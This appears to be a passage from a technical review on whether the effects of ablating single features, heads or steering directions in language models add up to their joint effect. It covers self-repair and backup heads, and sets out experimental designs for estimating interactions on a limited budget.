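*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports both single and cumulative ablations of SAE features. The task was indirect object identification with 16 possible names, and the measured output was the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Munigety trained a small SAE on GPT-2 Small and found features that fire when a particular name is the correct answer. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on other prompts.

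The cumulative ablations looked surprisingly mild:

| Features ablated together | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for the task. However, the single effect of 0.67 is an average over prompts with one particular answer, while the cumulative figures are averages over prompts with any of the 16 answers. If the answers are equally common, a feature that lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on a sixteenth of the prompts lowers the overall average by about 0.04. Ten such features should lower it by about 0.42, close to the measured drop of 0.39.

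For ten features, the cumulative result roughly matches the sum rule's prediction, although the first feature alone lowered the average by 0.11 instead of 0.04. This is a weak test of additivity, because each prompt has one correct answer and so strongly activates few of the ablated features. The model may well have redundant pathways, since it usually answers correctly even without the feature for the right name, but the cumulative averages don't show whether the ablated features are redundant with one another.

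Single effects may also fail to carry over to new prompts. In a separate set of measurements, Munigety reworded the sentences and found that the features fired nearly as strongly as before, but their average single effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Adding up the original effects would then overestimate the joint effect on the reworded sentences, even if the features did not interact.

### Direct comparisons for attention heads

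In several experiments on attention heads, the single-ablation effects of randomly chosen heads tend to add up to the joint effect, but those of heads that serve the same function often do not. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating a redundant group of eleven heads together had nearly twice the summed effect of ablating each one alone, while the effects for a random set of the same size were approximately additive.

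The sum of separate effects can also be too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. In four models, the damage from ablating the five strongest of these heads plus the damage from ablating the rest of their group was well over the damage from ablating the whole group. A ceiling may explain some of this, since no ablation can destroy more than the whole benefit the model gets from the repetition.

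*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tests ten heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect was 0.963 times the sum of the single effects for one kind of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The paper attributes the excess to dependencies between heads.

The choice of metric is another possible explanation. The experimenters used KL divergence, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If ablating either of two heads shifts the logits in exactly the same way, and the two shifts add perfectly, then the joint effect is four times either single effect, or twice their sum. Repeating the comparison with a difference of logits would help separate the two explanations.

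A head's effect can even change sign when other heads are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 Small that works against the correct name. Its effect on the score difference was −1.25 in the otherwise intact model, −0.62 with one earlier head ablated, and +0.27 with a group of heads that promote the correct name ablated instead. Its single effect suggests that removing the head would increase the score difference, but in the last case removal would decrease it.

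An attention head and an MLP can also interact. Khemais ablated one head and one MLP together in three examples from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured a non-negligible interaction in each. Three examples are too few to estimate how common such interactions are.

### Sixteen steering directions

Additive models did much worse in the steering experiment of Ma and colleagues. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions, each for a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B. For each combination, they measured accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of the 14 subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They fitted the additive models to half of the combinations and predicted accuracy for the other half.

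| | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Variation left unexplained | 64% | 39% |

Here too, the additive model was fitted to joint runs. The pairwise model did better in ten of the 14 subjects, but the results varied widely. In chemistry, it raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71, while in law the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With 137 coefficients and 512 fitting runs, the pairwise model can fit chance patterns in the combinations it was fitted to, which may explain why it did worse in some subjects.

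The fall from 0.978 to 0.587 may not be due to steering alone, because the two experiments differ in other ways. The ablated features shared a layer, whereas the steering directions were in 16 different layers, so one could change the effect of another. The outcome measure also switched from logits to accuracy, which changes only when the logits cross a threshold. Suppose the right answer trails by 1.5 logits and each of two directions adds 1 logit to it. Neither direction alone corrects the answer but both together do, so accuracy shows an AND interaction even though the effects on the logits add exactly.

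### Suppressing features in pairs and triples

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested much stronger interventions. They chose three features of Qwen3-1.7B that are active when the model answers questions about itself or its interests. To suppress a feature, they subtracted a fixed multiple of its direction at every token, whether or not the feature was active. They then asked the model for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre, tasks with no obvious connection to the features.

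Suppressing any one feature at the chosen strength left these answers intact. Suppressing two features left the recipe and the tyre instructions readable for most pairs, but ruined the engine explanation for every pair. Suppressing all three damaged the answers to every task. Some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes in place of the ingredients or difficulty level.

Suppressing three features together pushes the activations further than suppressing one, so the damage might come from distance alone. To check, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered along random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. The invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. They also suppressed five other triples of active features at the same strength and found no such codes in 360 answers. However, between 8% and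 54% of the answers with these other triples were degenerate, meaning very short or stuck repeating a word or character, compared with 4% for the original triple. The controls show that the original triple causes an unusual kind of damage, but that strongly suppressing other features together can also cause damage.

Gemma-2-2B shows more clearly how the effect grows with strength. The table shows the share of degenerate answers on the same three tasks. Negative strengths suppress a feature and positive ones amplify it.

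| Strength per feature | One feature | Three features together |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0% | 44.4% |
| −200 | 0% | 2.8% |
| −100 | 0% | 0% |
| +100 | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 0% | 58.3% |
| +400 | 38.9% | 100% |

At a strength of 100, neither column shows any damage. At +200, the single feature still does no detectable damage, but the three together ruin more than half of the answers. The table gives single-feature results for only one of the three, so it isn't enough to calculate the sum rule's full prediction. The length of the push again doesn't explain the result. The three directions are almost at right angles, so their combined push at +200 has a length of about 345. Random pushes of that length ruined 1.7% of answers, and the single feature at +400, which is a longer push, ruined 38.9%.

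Some of the apparent interaction may come from the detector. It misses answers that reuse whole phrases, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found conditions in which it flagged nothing although the vocabulary had shrunk to about a third of its usual variety. A single-feature ablation can therefore score zero even if it does moderate damage. If three moderate effects add up and cross the detector's threshold, they look like an interaction between features that have no effect alone.

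### Why addition fails at larger doses

The curvature formula implies that the interaction between two small edits grows faster with the dose than their single effects do. Suppose two features each lower the output by 1 and their interaction is −0.1, so the sum rule predicts −2.0 and the true joint effect is −2.1. If each single effect stays proportional to the dose and the curvature stays constant, a tenfold dose multiplies each single effect by 10, to −10, and the interaction by 100, also to −10. The sum rule then predicts −20, but the joint effect is −30.

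The assumption that curvature is constant is itself reliable only for small edits. A large edit can saturate attention, switch on inactive neurons or let one direction dominate the normalisation. If each edit alone stays just below such a threshold but the combination crosses it, steering runs with single edits will show little sign of the change.

Zero ablation partly avoids this because it removes no more of a feature than is present and leaves the feature at a value that is common on other prompts. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token gives inactive features negative values, which the SAE never produces. Training did little to constrain how later layers respond to such values.

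Steering also removes the limit that sparsity places on interactions. Under zero ablation, two features in the same layer interact only on prompts where both fire. Steering pushes activations along both features' directions on every token the researcher edits, so the features can interact on every prompt.

### Combining steering vectors

Studies of steering vectors usually apply a weaker test than the sum rule. They count a combination as a success if it produces several behaviours at once, even if each is weaker than it was alone. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined vectors that make a model answer in another language, comply with harmful requests or give short answers. In four models, they could steer two of these behaviours at once by adding each vector at its own best layer and strength, but combining all three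 worked only partly. The vectors were roughly at right angles to each other, and combinations became less reliable as the angle between them narrowed.

*ORBIT* (2026) gives examples of vectors that overlap more. At one layer, the vectors for a concise style and an expert style had a cosine of −0.45, and those for a casual style and an empathetic style had a cosine of 0.46. Adding equal amounts of the concise and expert vectors weakens the push along each vector's direction by 45%, while adding equal amounts of the casual and empathetic vectors strengthens it by 46%.

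Either result could occur without an interaction. If the expert vector alone makes answers longer, the sum rule predicts that it will offset some of the concise vector's effect. A researcher who tests the concise vector only for brevity and the expert vector only for expertise doesn't measure this cross-effect, and so mistakes it for interference. Applying the sum rule to both behaviours requires measuring four single effects, one for each vector on each behaviour.

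The evidence on where to add the vectors is mixed. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier work in which several vectors in one layer interfered destructively, and other work in which vectors in separate layers combined more successfully. As Kang and colleagues describe them, those studies also used different behaviours, so the choice of layer may not explain the difference.

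*Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) tested two interventions on attention heads, moving one set of heads while keeping the task fixed. When the two sets were in nearby layers, the combined improvement was 96% of the summed single improvements in one model and 119% in another. Moving one set to early layers, far from the other, lowered these figures to 79% and 70%. In a third model, whose two sets were originally far apart, bringing them together raised the figure to 108%. The pattern was reversed in *Accordion*, which pruned whole layers. Widely spaced removals added up almost exactly, but adjacent ones did not. Distance between layers therefore does not predict additivity by itself, and a rule learned from one kind of intervention may be wrong for another.

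## Why does self-repair defeat predictions from single ablations?

When a researcher ablates one component, later components often change their outputs in ways that offset the loss. This self-repair can make two important features both look irrelevant. Suppose

A1 = 1
A2 = 1 − A1
Y = A1 + A2

Feature 2 is a backup that stays off while feature 1 is on.

| Run | A1 | A2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1 | 0 | 1 |
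| Ablate feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither single ablation changes the output, so the sum rule predicts that ablating both features won't either. But ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The rule fails because feature 1 acts on feature 2. The features don't interact in producing the output, since the equation for Y is a plain sum.

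The additive-outcome formula of Kekić and colleagues allows one feature to influence another, but it requires runs in which both features are off and the researcher has set at most one of them. There are no such runs here, because exactly one feature is on in every untouched and single-ablation run, so none of the formula's three averages can be computed.

A researcher who is sure that the output is additive can still find the joint result by switching on the backup, feature 2, in the intact model. The output rises to 2, so feature 2 contributes 1 when it is on. Subtracting that 1 from the output with feature 1 ablated gives 0, the correct joint result. But this method depends on additivity. If the output were A1 OR A2, switching the backup on would leave it at 1, as it would in a model whose output is always 1. No run that sets a single feature can distinguish these two models, but ablating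 both features gives 0 in the OR model and 1 in the constant one. The joint effect is therefore as undetermined as it was with a third copy of the information, even though this example has no hidden cause.

Repair is usually partial. Suppose feature 1 contributes 1 unit to the output, and feature 2 is a backup that restores a fraction r of that contribution when feature 1 is ablated. Ablating feature 1 alone lowers the output by 1 − r, ablating feature 2 alone does nothing, and ablating both lowers it by 1. The sum rule, which adds the two single-ablation effects, therefore underestimates the joint loss by r. With r = 0.7, it predicts a loss of 0.3 instead of 1.

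### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair was first observed in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the model's behaviour on this task to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Heads called name movers attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and copy it to the output, while other heads direct them away from the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, several heads that normally contribute little, which they call backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. The model still did well after losing any one MLP except the first, but couldn't do the task at all after losing every MLP beyond the first.

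One suspected cause of self-repair was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary for it. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the favoured token changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated. Late MLPs, which normally lower the favoured token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

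The two responses have different consequences for joint ablation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with an output y = x + f, where f is a later component that reacts to x. A backup has f = 0 while x is intact and replaces x when it is missing. An eraser has f = −x. With x naturally at 1, the outputs are:

| | Untouched | Remove x | Remove f | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
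| Eraser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is −1 in both rows. Single ablations show that the eraser matters, because removing it raises the output, but they don't reveal the backup.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads and from narrow tasks to general text. They define repair as a head's direct contribution minus the damage done by ablating it. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. An average repair rate over one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the joint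 effect of several ablations on any particular prompt.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no backup component. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the stream and resample ablation shrank it 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They capped extreme ratios to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

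They also traced some of the MLP response to small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is ablated. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not use one fixed list of neurons to ablate along with the head.

### Eleven heads in two groups

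Conditional co-ablation, a method from 2026, looks for backups by removing the main components and then ablating each remaining one. Its main test uses the indirect-object task, where the intact model favours the correct name by 2.57 logits. The redundant group of eleven heads mentioned earlier consists of three name movers and eight documented backups. The table gives the loss from zero-ablating the name movers, the backups, and all eleven heads together.

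| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The sum rule is nearly right within each group. The backups compensate whether one name mover is ablated or all three, so repair reduces both the single and joint effects. The rule fails only when name movers and backups are ablated together, and then the damage is 1.9 times the sum. Checking additivity on the name movers alone would therefore not reveal the large error in the prediction for all eleven heads.

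Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct support for the correct name. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads then rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The documented backups therefore supplied only about half of the heads' compensation. Much of the rest came from other heads, some of which had been reducing support for the correct name.

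### What the intact model can fail to reveal

The paper on conditional co-ablation proves that some backups leave no trace in the usual measurements. Let q be 1 while the main heads are present and 0 once they are gone, and let b be the activity of a backup, naturally 1. The output is

output = q + (1 − q)·b

An irrelevant head can have the same activity as the backup, 1, without ever affecting the output. In the intact model q = 1, so the term containing b vanishes. Ablating either head then leaves the output unchanged, and the output's gradient with respect to either activity is zero. Any score based only on a head's own activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore be the same for both heads. Once the main heads are gone, the output equals b, so ablating the backup removes the output completely, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

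This backup is harder to find than the one in the opening example. In the opening example, the gradient of Y with respect to A2 is 1 even while feature 2 is off, so a gradient would reveal the backup although an ablation would not. When q and b are each 0 or 1, the formula in the proof is q OR b, so b could be a second copy that is always active, without responding to anything, and makes no difference until the main heads fail.

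The proof covers only measurements of each head separately. Relations between heads can still reveal which heads are backups. Without any ablation, ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers identified the documented backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did.

### Adding up the interactions

The method scores each candidate head u by how much its effect grows:

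score of u = size of u's effect after removing the main heads − size of u's effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in logits across tokens, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that shifts every token's logit equally therefore counts as zero.

To see what the comparison measures, call the set of main heads S. By definition,

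effect of u after removing S = joint effect of S and u − joint effect of S

Both joint effects expand into single effects and interactions. Every term that doesn't involve u appears in both expansions and cancels. What remains is u's single effect plus every interaction between u and at least one member of S. Subtracting u's single effect leaves only the interactions:

change in u's effect = sum of all interactions between u and members of S

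With three main heads, this sum contains seven interactions, of which three are pairwise, three are three-way and one is four-way. The method measures their total without estimating each one. Not counting the run without ablations, this takes 283 evaluations of the prompt set for 141 candidates, whereas measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567.

The total can be small even when individual interactions are large, because positive and negative interactions cancel. The score can also miss an interaction that the total includes, because it compares the magnitudes of two effects and ignores their signs. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the head whose effect changed sign interacted strongly with the ablated heads, but its effect became smaller in magnitude, so a score based only on the difference between the two names' logits would rank it low.

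### How well conditional co-ablation finds backups

The experimenters ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by this score and evaluated the ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. Random guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
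| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present. Despite the good ROC-AUC, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed. A search of 5,000 sets of three heads found the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in output and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance, so general disruption of the model doesn't explain why the backups rise in the ranking.

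Conditional effects also predict the joint effect better. Ablating one of the eight backups had an average effect of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 after the name movers were ablated. Eight times 0.102 is 0.82, and adding the 0.28 from the name movers gives 1.10, much closer to the measured 1.30 than the sum rule's 0.67. The remaining gap comes from interactions among the backups, which testing them one at a time cannot capture.

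The experimenters also tested whether the selected heads completed the circuit. They measured how much removing the main heads lowered the score, first in the full model and then with only the circuit's heads active. The difference between the two results is the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. But the heads selected by the ranking without subtraction reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup, so low incompleteness is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

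Outside GPT-2 the results are less decisive. In eight models from six families, the experimenters removed the four strongest induction heads, which help to continue repeated sequences, together with ten more heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. But choosing heads by a gradient-based score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much, so the method did not show the clear advantage it had in GPT-2 Small. In a separate comparison across four groups of main heads in GPT-2 Small, the average rank correlation between the scores and the repair each head actually contributed was only 0.12.

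The method also needs the analyst to supply the main heads. It tolerates an incomplete list, since removing just one name mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. A list free of unrelated heads may be harder to get in newer models. Across five of them, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurt accuracy only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on how the circuits were found. The method can be checked directly only against documented backups, which are all attention heads and have been documented for just one task in one 124-million-parameter model. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features compensate for each other in the same way.

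### Dormant backups or constant opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is a steady response already present in the intact model, rather than a component that switches on after a failure, as the word "backup" suggests. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activity in steps from its value on one statement to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

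Of 81 downstream neurons and directions, 68 changed their contribution to the verdict roughly in proportion to the step, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted two others fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern. In the conditional co-ablation data, the average damage from ablating a backup also rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104, as the experimenters weakened the name movers from full strength to zero in four equal steps.

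If the backup responds linearly, a mild intervention can reveal the response. In the opening example, lowering A1 from 1 to 0.9 raises A2 from 0 to 0.1, and a researcher who records A2 could extrapolate to full ablation. A backup with a threshold would show no change until the intervention crossed it. Ahmad and colleagues still needed joint interventions to find their linear relationships, because they measured each downstream contribution by intervening on it while the main neurons were altered. The relationships also held only within the natural range of activity, and they tested the four larger models on a single task.

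Even steady responses to single ablations need not add up when the ablations are combined. In the models with two main neurons, altering both at a low strength moved the downstream components by more than the sum of the effects of altering each alone. Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. With each removal, the heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less, until almost no suppression was left and further ablations could produce little more compensation from these heads. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, which suggests that the signal also reaches them by other routes.

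The two accounts also differ on how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimate. The gap may be due to their different interventions, since replacing a neuron's activity with its value on a matching statement doesn't have to shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a head usually does.

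### Is self-repair a hidden confounder?

Unlike a hidden confounder, which acts on the features from upstream, a backup responds downstream. Leaving a backup out of the analysis doesn't bias the measured effect of ablating feature 1, because the backup's response is part of that effect. The error comes from using that measurement to predict the effect of a joint ablation in which the backup can no longer respond.

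A hidden upstream cause can still produce some of the same data as self-repair. Let U be a hidden cause with A1 = U, on a prompt where U = 1. Feature 2 could be a backup (A2 = 1 − A1, Y = A1 + A2), a second copy (A2 = U, Y = A1 OR A2) or an alternative used on other prompts (A2 = 1 − U, Y = A1 + A2). Each cell gives A1, A2 and Y, in that order.

| Feature 2 is | Untouched | Ablate 1 | Ablate 2 | Ablate both |
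|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| A second copy | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| An alternative | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Ablating feature 1 while recording feature 2 and the output lets us distinguish between a backup, an alternative, and a second copy driven by the same hidden cause. We can't distinguish a backup from a second copy by recording only the output on this prompt. Recording both features without intervening doesn't distinguish a backup from an alternative, even on prompts where U = 0.

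In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed what the previous layer had written. Something upstream could have driven both layers in opposite directions. To check, they scaled the previous layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size and measured the next layer's response. The opposition grew nearly in proportion, as expected if the next layer reacts directly to the previous one. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which is another reason for caution about generalising from its backup heads.

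A shared upstream cause and a downstream response can also act together. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, which both name movers and backups can read, and that the name movers normally cancel this signal after acting. As evidence, they report that the backups began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers usually read. If this account is right, ablating the name movers leaves the signal in place for the backups, while ablating the signal should disable both groups.

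## How should a joint effect be estimated when only some joint runs are affordable?

Anyone who holds a network's weights can simply run the joint ablation. For one known set of features, this objection is correct.

Inference still helps in a search, where it can reduce the 75 million possible sets of five features out of 100 to a shortlist that the researcher then runs. It also saves money when each outcome is expensive to score, as with long agent tasks, and it can use old logs of single ablations.

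### Before any joint run

Step 1 is to choose the prompts, the output measure and how to average the results. For example, the researcher might predict the mean change in a logit difference over prompts where all the features fire. Choosing in advance keeps the researcher from later picking whichever measure happens to look additive. The researcher should also decide which sets of features to make predictions for, because predicting the effect of removing two features from an intact model requires different data than predicting the effect of removing half of the features.

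The edit itself is worth checking at this point. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a natural way to zero a head in GPT-2 Small by overwriting a slice of the attention block's output. The block has already mixed its heads together by then, so the edit removes a bit of many heads. On a copying task, its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of correct single-head ablations, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

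Step 2 is to use the causal order to separate parallel features from linked ones. Features from one SAE at one layer are parallel, but features in different layers may be linked. If they are, the sum of their single-ablation effects counts the shared path twice.

Step 3 is to record the activity of all K analysed features in every single-ablation run. This adds K numbers per token position and no extra forward passes. The recordings can be used to check whether a link between two features matters. Suppose ablating feature 2 reduces its activity from 4 to 0 and lowers the output by 2, while ablating feature 1 lowers the output by 1.5 and also reduces feature 2 from 4 to 3. If feature 2's effect is proportional to its activity, 0.5 of that 1.5 passed through feature 2. The sum rule predicts a joint drop of 3.5, but if the features have separate terms in the output, the correct figure is 3.0,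 because the sum rule counts that 0.5 twice.

### Testing the sum rule

Step 4 is to run a small random sample of joint ablations and compare each with the sum of its single effects, prompt by prompt. The researcher should draw the sample from the sets being predicted and choose the acceptable error beforehand. If all 20 sets in a sample fall within that error, up to 14% of all sets could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 sets with no failures.

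If the predictions are all off by the same factor, multiplying them by one number may correct them. Erramilli (2026) tried this in *Mechanistic Tomography* with gradient-based predictions for a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences. At the larger of two intervention strengths, the predictions were too high and explained 82% of the variation in new joint runs. Multiplying them all by one fitted number raised this to 96%, and eight joint runs were nearly enough to estimate that number.

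Sometimes an additive model is enough. Erramilli also steered Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, each in a different layer, and measured its tendency to refuse requests. An additive model fitted to joint runs explained 98.3% of the variation for new combinations and new prompts, at a steering strength that the fit had not used. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of directions did not detectably improve the average error, although the data could not rule out an improvement of slightly more than 5%.

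### When the sum rule fails

Step 5 is to correct for the likely source of the errors. If they come from particular pairs of features, the researcher can fit a term for each of those pairs. If features interact heavily or share a hidden cause, the researcher can treat them as a block and run that block's combinations jointly, which the partition result of Kekić and colleagues allows when the blocks are additive. If a backup component seems likely, the researcher can remove the suspected main components and measure the others again, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

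Grouping features into blocks and fitting interactions between blocks can require far fewer coefficients than fitting every pair of features. Erramilli measured 240 subsets of 13 heads from GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit: three name movers, eight backups, and two negative name movers, which reduce the correct name's logit. Fitting a separate term for every pair of heads would take 78 coefficients. A model with no interactions between the three groups had an average error of 0.386 logits on new subsets. Adding one term for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced the error to 0.259, while a term for name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377.

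But on one prompt template, removing all the name movers and backups together did 2.3 times the damage predicted from the two groups' separate effects, much as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Few subsets in the prediction test included nearly all of both groups, so this interaction hardly affected the average error. A researcher who plans to remove whole groups should therefore measure the effect of removing them together.

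### Checking the prediction on new runs

Step 6 is to report the error on joint runs not used in the fit. These runs should include combinations that separate the possible explanations. For instance, if features 1 and 2 were always ablated together during fitting, the data cannot distinguish an effect of feature 1, an effect of feature 2 and an interaction between them. Repeating the same combinations does not help, because all three explanations predict the same results for them.

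New prompts are also necessary, because selecting the largest effects on one set of prompts partly selects for luck. Huang chose the top five heads on one half of the data and measured them on the other half, where their average effect was clearly larger than that of 1,000 random draws of heads. For joint predictions, the report should give the largest errors as well as the average, for each number of features removed.

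### What the runs cost

The table counts settings, where a setting is one choice of which features to ablate, run on every prompt. For the regression rows, the count is the number of coefficients, because fitting them requires at least that many settings.

| Design | Settings for K features | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | K | 16 | 100 |
| All pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 120 | 4,950 |
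| Additive regression | K + 1 | 17 | 101 |
| Pairwise regression | 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 | 137 | 5,051 |
| Every subset | 2^K | 65,536 | about 10^30 |

For 16 features, running the intact model, every single ablation and every pair also takes 137 settings. These runs give each pair's exact interaction when no other feature is ablated, which suits predictions for small sets. Regression on random subsets estimates each interaction averaged over different combinations of other ablated features, which suits predictions for large sets.

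A regression needs more joint runs than the minimum of one per coefficient. When Ma and colleagues fitted a pairwise model with 137 coefficients to random subsets, it ranked new combinations better than the additive model in only 9 of 18 settings with 160 subsets, in 17 with 192, and in all 18 with 224. Rankings also stabilise with fewer runs than estimates of interaction strength do. When Ma and colleagues drew new subsets for the same prompts, the additive model's rank correlation typically varied by 0.4%, while the additivity residual varied by 14%.

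Even an additive fit takes many joint runs when a model has thousands of components. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 joint runs per image for a classifier with 2,306 components and 200,000 for one with 82,944.

### One budget from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model less sycophantic by ablating two, three or four of 16 features from one SAE at one layer. There are 2,500 such sets, but the researcher can run only 300 settings, each on 200 prompts. The output is the logit of the flattering answer minus that of the honest one, averaged over the 200 prompts. The acceptable error is 0.2. All the results below are invented.

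| Settings | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | No ablation |
| 16 | Single ablations |
| 40 | Random joint sets, to test the sum rule |
| 173 | More joint sets, to fit the pairwise model |
| 50 | Joint sets kept out of the fit |
| 20 | Final candidates |

Ablating features 1 to 6 separately lowers the output by 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The other ten features do almost nothing. According to the sum rule, the best set is features 1 to 4, with a predicted drop of 2.3.

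The sum rule is accurate to within 0.1 for 37 of the 40 random sets. It overestimates the drop by 0.5 for a set containing features 1 and 2, and underestimates it by 1.6 for two sets containing features 5 and 6. The researcher could have missed the second error by chance. If the sample contains equal shares of the three sizes, a random set has a 1 in 36 chance of including a given pair, so about a third of the time a sample of 40 sets would not include that pair.

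The researcher therefore runs 173 more sets, balanced so that each pair appears about six times in total, and fits the pairwise model to 230 settings, including the single ablations and the untouched run. In the fitted model, features 5 and 6 back each other up, with an interaction of −1.6, and features 1 and 2 overlap, with an interaction of +0.5. The best set is now features 1, 3, 5 and 6, with a predicted drop of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 3.2.

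On the 50 sets kept out of the fit, the sum rule has an average error of 0.12, but it is off by 1.6 on the two sets that contain both features 5 and 6. The pairwise model has an average error of 0.06, and its error never exceeds 0.2.

The researcher uses the last 20 settings to test the 19 sets with the largest predicted drops and the set that the sum rule ranks highest. Ablating features 1, 3, 5 and 6 lowers the output by 3.0, while ablating features 1 to 4 lowers it by 1.8. The measured 3.0 is the number to report, since the prediction was used only to find the set.

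This search took 60,000 forward passes, compared with 500,000 for all 2,500 sets. On a small model with short prompts, a researcher might well prefer to run all the sets. The reduction matters more when each outcome takes longer to measure. If every setting required fifty half-hour agent tasks, even the 300 settings would take 7,500 hours.

### Sixteen runs instead of 32

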